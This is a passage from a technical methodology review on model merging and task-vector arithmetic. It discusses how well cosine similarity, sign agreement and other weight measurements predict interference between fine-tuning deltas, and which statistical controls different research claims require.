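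For control tasks, researchers need to show that any change in scores is negligible. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which require researchers to decide in advance how large a change they will treat as negligible. If that limit is 2 points and the paired standard error is 1.4, even identical average scores give a 90% confidence interval of ±2.3 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence. A standard error of 0.7 narrows the interval to ±1.2 points, which is within the limit.

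One check is to use the same method to compare two samples from one unchanged model, which should show no effect. For delta arithmetic, the opposite check is to add a delta back to its own starting checkpoint at scale 1. The result should match the trained model's scores, and if it doesn't, the software or the files are faulty.

### Retraining after a subtraction

The retraining test needs a matched comparison model, which the robot drawer experiment lacked. It also needs several measurements early in training, because long retraining can erase the difference the test is meant to measure. When Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues continued distilling students that had received different deltas, the students ended up performing about equally well.

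### Can measurements of the weights predict a merge?

On their own, the simplest measurements of two deltas predict little about whether they will interfere, so they can't replace testing the merged model. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and compared the results with 28 measurements taken before merging. The correlation between the deltas' cosine similarity and merge success ranged from −0.001 to 0.082. The overlap of their leading input directions predicted success no better.

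Combining the measurements worked better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 on pairs that included an unseen task. Correlations of that size account for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation. The most consistent warning sign was a large distance between the two models' gradients, but measuring it requires sample data as well as weights. Nobody has shown that these results hold for language models trained with RL.

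*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA adapters for language models, trained without RL. In its question-answering experiment, each adapter taught the model one fact. Neither the adapter's length nor its largest singular value predicted whether the fact would survive merging, with rank correlations of about 0.1. Facts that the base model had nearly got right survived more often, perhaps simply because the adapter's change is still large enough to correct a near miss after merging dilutes it.

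If that pattern extends to RL, which often reinforces answers the base model can already produce, RL deltas should survive merging fairly well. But Rahamim and colleagues treat ease of merging as mainly a property of each adapter, while Zhou, Zhao and colleagues find that it also depends on the merging method and on what the adapter is merged with. Neither result therefore supports a general rule.

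Counting sign conflicts may add nothing to the cosine. If the entries of two deltas follow a joint normal distribution, the share of matching signs is

agreement = 1 − arccos(cosine)/π

For McClendon's cosine of 0.061, this gives 51.9%, the same as the agreement measured on the weights both adapters changed. We should expect near-chance agreement from any two nearly orthogonal deltas, whether or not they merge well.

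### The alignment result in Thinking at the Right Size

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues used cosine similarity to test whether a transplanted delta resembled the one that training the recipient directly would have produced. They compared the base model's distillation delta with each variant's own, so a high cosine is a good sign in this test.

| Variant | Transfer | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
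| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Reliable | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | Reliable | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, hybrid | Reliable | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Reliable | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Partly reliable | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Partly reliable | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unreliable | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The hybrid models can answer directly or reason first. Transfer was more reliable for groups of models with higher cosines. The deltas were nearly equal in length, so they differed mainly in direction.

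Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues call this analysis correlational and preliminary. It covers only seven models, and the lowest cosine comes from the only Llama model, so the cosine may just reflect a model family that differs in other ways. Much of the thinking models' loss also came from malformed markers, so part of the apparent link is between cosine and formatting.

The measurement is also impractical as an early check, because computing the second delta requires distilling the recipient, which is the training the transplant was supposed to avoid. Both deltas come from distillation, so the result doesn't give a threshold for RL deltas.

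### Does a low cosine mean little interference?

Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, argue that it does. Let Lᵢ be the error on task i. To first order, adding the other deltas changes it by

Gᵢ ≈ Σ sⱼ ∇Lᵢ·τⱼ, summed over the other tasks j

Since training moves the weights against the gradient, they replace ∇Lᵢ with kᵢτᵢ, where kᵢ is negative:

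Gᵢ ≈ kᵢ Σ sⱼ τᵢ·τⱼ

If the deltas are orthogonal, every product is zero and the interference disappears. But a whole delta doesn't have to point along the gradient at the starting weights. The formula also predicts that deltas with a positive cosine will reduce each other's error, because kᵢ is negative, so it can't explain why a high cosine would be harmful.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They subtracted one shared vector from all eight CLIP deltas, chosen to lower the cosines between the deltas without hurting the individual models. Accuracy after adding the deltas rose from 69.1% to 75.2% on a small CLIP model and from 84.5% to 87.5% on a larger one. When they chose the vector to raise the cosines instead, accuracy fell to 31.8% and 55.5%, below the pretrained models' 48.0% and 64.5%, although the individual models still averaged above 90%.

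McClendon describes this as direct causal evidence that cosine drives merge quality, but the experiment also shifts the merged model by a different amount than the individual models. If the shared vector is δ, each individual model moves by −δ, while adding eight deltas at scale s moves the merged model by −8sδ. At a scale of 0.3, that is 2.4 times as far. The individual models could keep working after the smaller shift while the merged model broke under the larger one. The experiment shows that a large shared component can ruin a sum, and a smaller scale might partly prevent this.

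Marczak and colleagues, who proposed the Iso-CTS merging method, found no clear correlation between the share of the gain kept and the cosine between each delta and the merged one. The cosines were all similar, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. This doesn't contradict the results of Xiong and colleagues, who forced the cosines well outside their natural range.

Marczak and colleagues found that the proportion of each delta lying within the merged delta's leading directions was a better predictor. It correlated at 0.88 with the share of the gain kept. Groups of similar tasks, such as recognising digits, had high alignment and merged well, so the correlation may partly reflect tasks that help one another. This result also comes from supervised image models.

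Two updates to the same matrix can interfere even when their cosine is zero. Suppose the updates are u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, which makes their cosine zero. Any input with a component along v triggers both updates, so each one disturbs the other's task.

Real deltas show a milder version of this. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.083 between eight supervised CLIP deltas. The overlap of their leading input directions was 0.179, about ten times the 0.018 expected by chance. McClendon acknowledges that the AppWorld measurements don't rule out the same overlap in RL deltas. A low cosine makes the sum less likely to overshoot badly, but only tests on the merged model can show how much the deltas interfere.

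### Which tests matter for which claim

Someone who claims only that a merged model is useful needs fair baselines, a scale chosen on separate questions, a paired comparison and control tasks. The source of the gain matters less, since clearer formatting also helps users, although a better prompt might achieve it more easily. The random deltas are optional, because the model can be useful even if its makers are wrong about why it works.

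A claim about what RL changed also requires that the two checkpoints differ only by RL and that the unedited recipient get the same prompt as the edited one. The most informative extra tests are a count of unreadable answers and a comparison with an SFT delta of the same norm, trained on the same questions. The researcher also has to repeat the RL with several random seeds, because McNemar's test accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. A claim that subtraction removed a behaviour needs the retraining test as well.

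If the gain disappears once every answer is readable, the delta transferred a way of writing answers, though RL may still have caused the gain.
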